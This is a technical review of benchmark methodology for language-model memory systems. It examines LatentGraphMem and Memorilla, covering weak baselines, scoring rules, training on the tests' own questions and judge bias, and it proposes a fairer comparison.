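The team that proposes a memory system usually also runs the comparison with rival systems, choosing the documents, the rivals' settings and the scoring rule. Any of these choices can change the ranking. LatentGraphMem and Memorilla are worth checking because both score higher than the full text in their own tests, and both papers give enough detail to see where the lead comes from.

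### Test documents that already fit

Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed LatentGraphMem for long inputs, but their 2,600 test documents average 1,356 tokens, or two to three pages. A document of that length would fit many times over in the context window of any of their reader models.

NarrativeQA documents average 965 tokens in the LatentGraphMem test and 76,225 in Memorilla's, 79 times as long. Fallahpour and colleagues explain that NarrativeQA's question writers worked from plot summaries and never saw the books or scripts. Since 965 tokens is about the length of a plot summary, the LatentGraphMem test probably uses those summaries. If so, its reader model looks for each answer in the text the question was based on, which is much easier than finding it in a full book or script.

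Tests on short documents show how much information the write step loses, without mixing in the effects of length, but they can't show that a memory is worth having. Zhang, Yang and colleagues timed their system on inputs of 6,000 to 10,000 tokens but don't report its accuracy on those inputs separately.

Memorilla's tests cover a much wider range. The last column gives its lead over the best other method, in points of each test's main score:

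| Test | Average document (tokens) | Fits the reader's 32,768-token window | Memorilla's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMedQA | 300 | Always | −10.0 |
| LaMP-7 | 500 | Always | 1.5 |
| FactKG | 1,700 | Always | 3.9 |
| LaMP-4 | 7,600 | Always | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 11,900 | Sometimes | 0.4 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 31,600 | Sometimes | 13.7 |
| PersonalizationV4 | 50,500 | Never | −1.2 |
| NarrativeQA | 76,200 | Sometimes | −1.2 |

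Memorilla leads only on tests that average under 32,000 tokens, and it is slightly behind MemoRAG on the two longest tests. The tests differ in many ways besides length, so this doesn't prove that Memorilla gets worse as documents grow. But it has no measured accuracy advantage yet on the longest documents, where a memory should help most. Even these documents aren't long for a current frontier model, whose million-token window could hold 13 NarrativeQA books of average length.

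The long tests also handicap the full-text baseline. Fallahpour and colleagues stretched the reader's window to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the model's position information. For 10.8% of the NarrativeQA questions, the book exceeded even that window, and the software dropped the book's opening. On PersonalizationV4, where every input needed the stretched window, the full text scored 59.1%, barely above the 58.3% the reader gets without any chats. That is a fair result for this reader, but a model trained on long inputs might do much better.

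### A retrieval baseline that scores 14.6%

In the LatentGraphMem tests, the smallest reader answers 14.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with plain retrieval and 80.2% with the full text, which is only 1,310 tokens long.

Facts missed by the search could explain some of this gap. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* finds that similarity search is far more likely to return at least one relevant chunk than all the chunks a multi-hop question needs. But that test searches 6,296 chunks from 609 news articles. A 1,310-token document makes only about five chunks of 256 tokens, so a search that returns five chunks returns nearly the whole document. Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't give their chunk size or the number of chunks they retrieved.

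As a rough calculation, suppose the reader answers 80.2% of questions correctly when it has all the facts and none otherwise. For it to score 14.6%, the search would have to find all the facts for only 18% of the questions. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, a small embedding model found 70.1% of HotpotQA's relevant sentences within its top five results. If a question needs two facts and the search finds each independently 70% of the time, it finds both 49% of the time, and the reader should get at least 39% right.

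The other score in the same table suggests a different explanation. These are the HotpotQA results for all three readers, in percent:

| Reader | Full text, accuracy | Full text, ROUGE-L | Retrieval, accuracy | Retrieval, ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 29.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 77.1 | 51.5 | 15.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.6 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 |

With the two larger readers, retrieval scores very poorly on accuracy but slightly better than the full text on ROUGE-L. The paper's appendix describes accuracy as exact match, but that can't be right for the full text. An exactly matching answer has a ROUGE-L of 100%, so the average ROUGE-L can't be lower than the share of exact matches, yet the full text has an average ROUGE-L of 52.2% and an accuracy of 80.2%. The scorer must have accepted looser answers, perhaps any answer that contains the reference.

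That looser rule doesn't fit the retrieval scores. With SmolLM3, 84.7% of the retrieval answers count as wrong, yet those answers would need an average ROUGE-L of at least 44% for the overall average to reach 52.2%. HotpotQA's reference answers average 2.7 tokens, and a wrong answer that short usually shares no words with the right one. The scores make more sense if many of these answers contained the right name inside a longer sentence and the scorer rejected them. I can't tell from the paper whether that happened, but the accuracy figure is poor evidence that retrieval fails on HotpotQA.

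Memorilla's retrieval baseline is much stronger, though it could be stronger still. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) compared plain retrieval at equal token budgets with RAPTOR, the tree of summaries, and ReadAgent, which summarises each page and lets the model choose pages to reread. The best method at nearly every budget was plain retrieval with the retrieved chunks put back into document order instead of listed with the most similar first.

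GPT-4o answered 229 multiple-choice questions about documents averaging 184,000 tokens, with 30,000 tokens of retrieved text for each question. It scored 93.1% when the passages were in document order and 87.8% when they were ordered by similarity. Document order also beat RAPTOR and ReadAgent on full NarrativeQA stories, using a third as many tokens as ReadAgent. RAPTOR did better on every dataset when it retrieved only original text, without its summaries, although Zhou and colleagues had found RAPTOR the most accurate existing system on most of their tests.

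Fallahpour and colleagues order chunks by similarity in plain retrieval but keep MemoRAG's chunks in document order, so the two methods differ in more than MemoRAG's clues, as they state. Their NarrativeQA chunks are also tiny, with a median of 35 tokens, because many paragraphs in a film script are single lines of dialogue. Larger chunks in document order might close some of the two-point ROUGE-L gap between 50 retrieved chunks and Memorilla. But ordering helps most at tens of thousands of tokens, and those 50 chunks total only 3,612.

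### Two scores, two winners

Even with sound baselines, the choice of score can decide who wins. LatentGraphMem has the highest average accuracy with all three readers. By average ROUGE-L, MemGen beats it every time:

| Reader | LatentGraphMem, accuracy | MemGen, accuracy | Full text, accuracy | LatentGraphMem, ROUGE-L | MemGen, ROUGE-L | Full text, ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
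| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.08 | 44.03 | 52.11 | 38.61 | 48.11 | 34.63 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 58.64 | 49.58 | 50.70 | 44.16 | 47.87 | 37.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.34 | 54.56 | 54.74 | 49.73 | 58.42 | 52.61 |

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, LatentGraphMem scores lower on ROUGE-L than both MemGen and the full text. MemGen's lead over it comes entirely from NarrativeQA, where MemGen scores 63.9 against 37.6. Their accuracy on that test is almost identical, at 50.9% and 51.0%. A reader working from a list of triples probably answers with a bare name or phrase, and NarrativeQA's reference answers are more than twice as long as HotpotQA's. Such short answers score lower on ROUGE-L even when their content is right. The accuracy ranking therefore seems the better guide to whether the reader found the answer, provided the scorer applied the same rule to every system.

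Changing the instructions for answering can move a score by more than any memory does. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation for each LoCoMo question and varied only those instructions. The average F1 was 18.7 with one published prompt, 36.1 with another, and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for short answers. F1 penalizes extra words, so if the right answer is "Sweden", the reply "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 40.

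A trained memory can also train the reader model to use the preferred wording for answers. LatentPress may have done this, and Memorilla was trained on examples from the same tests.

### Training on the tests' own questions

Fallahpour and colleagues used the training questions of all eight tests in the last stage of Memorilla's training. The test questions were separate, as were the users in the personalisation tests. But the module was still trained on thousands of examples of how answers are phrased in each test, while plain retrieval had no such training. The one trained baseline, xRAG, was trained on the same final-stage questions but not on the 3.3 million earlier examples, and its module has 27 million weights, compared with Memorilla's 194 million.

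Memorilla's lead over MemoRAG in average score depends heavily on one of the eight tests. Over all eight, Memorilla averages 49.68, and MemoRAG's average works out at 47.5. Without PersonaMem-v2, one of the two tests on which Memorilla had extra training, the averages are 50.4 and 50.2. Fallahpour and colleagues note on their project page that the eight-test average combines different metrics.

Fallahpour and colleagues ran two controls to show that the gains come from the documents. In one, they trained an adapter, a set of weights added to the reader, on the same questions without any documents. Memorilla scored higher on every test, but its lead on PubMedQA and LaMP-7 was within the noise. On LaMP-7, a model that had never seen the user's tweets therefore did about as well as one with a memory of them. The comparison is also uneven, because the adapter's reader had four billion weights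 and Memorilla's had eight billion.

The other control is the noise test on FactKG, which used the smaller reader. Its results are more revealing next to the main ones:

| What the reader received | Reader's weights | FactKG accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim only | 8 billion | 66.0 |
| 50 retrieved facts as text | 8 billion | 78.4 |
| All the facts as text | 8 billion | 80.4 |
| Memorilla's tokens, made from noise | 4 billion | 76.6 |
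| Tokens from a trained module that never sees the claim, made from noise | 4 billion | 78.8 |
| Memorilla's tokens, made from the real facts | 4 billion | 82.6 |

The paper gives no score for the four-billion-weight reader given only the claim. If that score is near the larger reader's 66.0%, Memorilla gains about 17 points in total, six from real facts and the rest from training. In the fifth row, the reader gets vectors that contain nothing about the facts or the claim, yet it does about as well as a larger, untrained reader given 50 relevant facts.

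These vectors probably correct the reader's tendency to label claims false. True claims make up 89.5% of the claims that both Memorilla and retrieval got wrong, but only 28.7% of those both got right. Training can reduce that tendency without storing any evidence. Fallahpour and colleagues correctly conclude that Memorilla's gains don't come from adaptation alone, but on FactKG adaptation seems to account for most of them.

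The PersonaMem-v2 results are better evidence that the memory helps, because the variants that ignored the question, or used it only to pick chunks, scored at least nine points lower with the same training. But nobody has published the noise test for PersonaMem-v2, and a module that sees the question could also steer the reader model's style even without documents.

Feng and colleagues gave equal training to ElasticMem and the text memory they compared it with. For a strictly frozen reader, an equivalent would be to train 16 fixed vectors and place them in front of the retrieved passages. I expect this would remove much of Memorilla's lead over plain retrieval on FactKG.

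### Questions the reader can answer alone

Qwen3-8B answers 180 of the 500 TriviaQA questions correctly with no document. Memorilla raises that to 285, MemoRAG to 283 and 50 retrieved chunks to 278. At least 105 of Memorilla's correct answers therefore depend on the memory. However, every system's score also includes the questions Qwen3-8B can answer without a document, which makes the systems look more alike than they are.

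One remedy is to keep only the hard questions. PersonalizationV4 has a subset of 629 questions that the smaller reader got wrong either with no documents or with only the best-matching chat. On these, the larger reader scores 32.0% alone, 42.0% with either Memorilla or 50 retrieved chunks, 44.2% with Mem0 and 46.0% with MemoRAG. MemoRAG leads Memorilla by 4.0 points on this subset but by only 1.2 on the full test, so including the easy questions removes most of the difference.

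Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't report closed-book scores. Their "no memory" baseline gives the reader the full text, so it is unclear how many HotpotQA questions their readers could answer from training alone. In other teams' tests, closed-book scores on HotpotQA range from 16.7% exact match for a model with 7 billion weights to an F1 of 47.3 for one with 70 billion.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* adds a stricter check by requiring models to cite the lines that support each answer. An answer gets full credit only if both it and the cited lines are correct. Some of the tests include a planted fact that contradicts common knowledge. On those tests, the gap between how often models answered correctly and how often they also cited the correct lines widened. A model can't cite lines from a memory of 16 latent vectors, but planted contradictions would work with any memory.

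### Models as judges

Broad questions have no reference answer, so researchers working on graph methods usually ask a language model which of two answers is better. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judging in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* by running LightRAG twice on the same questions and comparing the two sets of answers. The result should have been a tie, but GPT-4o-mini gave one run 90% of the wins because that run's answers were longer and always came first. Four other judge models made the same mistake.

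Among answers of about 200 tokens, a length difference of only 25 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points in the win rate. Results also changed between repeated runs. In five identical comparisons of plain retrieval and FastGraphRAG, which ranks its findings with PageRank, each won twice and one was a tie.

The questions also had problems. Usually a model writes them from the opening and closing passages of each document. For the first Harry Potter novel, this produced questions about predicting box office success, and more than half of the mentions of characters and places were of minor ones from the first pages, such as Mr. Dursley. Forty people rated how well the text could answer the questions, giving them an average of 2.92 out of 5. Questions that a model wrote from randomly chosen parts of a knowledge graph, together with the source text, got 4.40.

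Zeng and colleagues then judged every pair of answers in both orders, evened out their lengths, allowed ties and repeated the whole comparison 25 times. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's win rate against plain retrieval fell from the published 66.7% to 39.1%, and plain retrieval won more often than LightRAG.

FastGraphRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG still beat plain retrieval, but by a smaller margin. Averaged over three collections, their wins exceeded their losses by fewer than 8 questions in 100. The advantage of graphs grew with the size of the collection and was again clearest on questions that connect many entities.

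These corrections have weaknesses too. Taking questions from a knowledge graph may favour systems that build one, and lengthening an answer to match its rival can add filler. The same small model also wrote the answers and judged them. Still, a win rate from a single run in a fixed order is close to worthless. The EffiRAG comparison by Zhang, Ma and colleagues avoids the worst of this by using both orders.

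### Beyond the task a memory was built for

Most memory systems come with results on the kind of task their designers had in mind. Chen and colleagues (June 2026) ran eight approaches, one of which was simply the full text, on five kinds of task. They added DCI-Lite, which builds no memory at all. It keeps the raw text in files and lets the model search them by keyword and read the parts it wants. The reader for most tasks was Qwen3-32B, and another copy of it judged the answers. A selection of the scores, in percent:

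| System | LoCoMo chats | HotpotQA, 9,811 passages | Logs of household tasks | Average rank over all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 87.5 | 32.2 | 3.67 |
| Full text | 61.5 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 58.0 | 83.5 | 10.9 | 4.17 |
| LightMem, which stores summaries | 62.0 | 78.5 | 9.4 | 5.11 |
| Mem-T, a trained memory for agents | 66.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 | 6.06 |

No system is best on every task. Mem-T is the best of these on chats but far behind HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA, and HippoRAG 2 does badly on logs of what an agent did, partly because of what it stores. For 60 questions about agents' logs, a stronger model checked whether the stored memory still contained the answer. The model could recover 10% of the answers from HippoRAG 2's facts, because the graph has no place for step numbers or actions. PlugMem, another system, still held 98% of the answers because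 it also keeps the raw log, but its search usually failed to retrieve them.

The study uses at most a few hundred questions per task, and on several tasks the differences are within the noise. Its full-text figure for HotpotQA isn't a true full-text result, because the paper's cost table lists only about 900 tokens per question and the passages wouldn't fit in the context window. Chen and colleagues also go on to propose a system based on DCI-Lite. A more important limit for this report is that none of the eight methods gives the reader latent tokens, so nobody has compared latent memories across tasks this way.

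### Small readers

Nearly all the latent-memory tests used reader models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception was xRAG's test on Mixtral 8x7B. Small readers handle long inputs badly, so giving them the full text is an easy baseline to beat.

Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study with a Qwen3 model of four billion weights, which shows how much this matters. The table covers finding facts in long inputs and answering questions about web-browsing logs:

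| System | Finding facts, 4 billion | Finding facts, 32 billion | Web logs, 4 billion | Web logs, 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 22.0 | 82.0 | 19.7 | 43.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| LightMem | 40.0 | 62.0 | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| DCI-Lite | 28.0 | 60.0 | 28.3 | 37.2 |

HippoRAG 2 beat the full text by 28 points at finding facts with the small model but lost by 8 with the large one. The larger model also built the memories, so they should have improved too, but scores with the full text improved more. Memorilla's lead over full context with an eight-billion-parameter reader could shrink or reverse in the same way. Latent memories might also gain from a better reader, and only a test with a large open model can show whether they or full context would gain more.

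### A test that would settle the ranking

A fair test would need these features:

- Every memory serves the same large reader with open weights, which latent tokens require. The testers also run that reader closed-book, and with only the passages that contain the answer, to set a floor and a ceiling.
- The collections lie on both sides of the reader's window. The 609 articles in MultiHop-RAG come to 1.2 million tokens, just over the window of current frontier models, and the textbook collections that Zeng and colleagues used run up to 5 million. Every method gets the same collection. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, the full-text reader got a smaller set of articles that always included the right ones, while retrieval had to search all 609, so the two results aren't directly comparable.
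- Each memory runs at several reader budgets. A limit of 16 tokens suits vectors, and a limit of 10,000 suits passages, so a single budget favours one design from the start. Laitenberger and colleagues used budgets from 500 to 40,000 tokens, and adding 16 and 128 would cover the latent designs. Retrieved passages go in document order.
- All the memories learn from the same questions, taken from datasets outside the test. Plain retrieval gets its own trained vectors, and every trained memory also runs with noise in place of its documents.
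- One prompt asks for the answers, and the testers report exact match, F1 and a judge's verdict side by side. The judge sees each pair in both orders, may declare a tie, and repeats the comparison. Some documents contain altered facts, which exposes answers that come from the reader's training.

The number of questions also matters. On TriviaQA, Memorilla and plain retrieval disagreed on about 36% of the questions. At that rate, 500 questions are enough to distinguish two systems only if their scores differ by at least about five points, and detecting a three-point difference takes roughly 1,500.

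The text half of such a test is affordable. Laitenberger and colleagues did all their retrieval on a laptop and ran about two billion tokens through OpenAI's models. The latent half would be more expensive because most of these systems need training for the chosen reader. Memorilla's training used four H100 GPUs for a reader with eight billion weights, and training for this test would have to backpropagate errors through a much larger reader.
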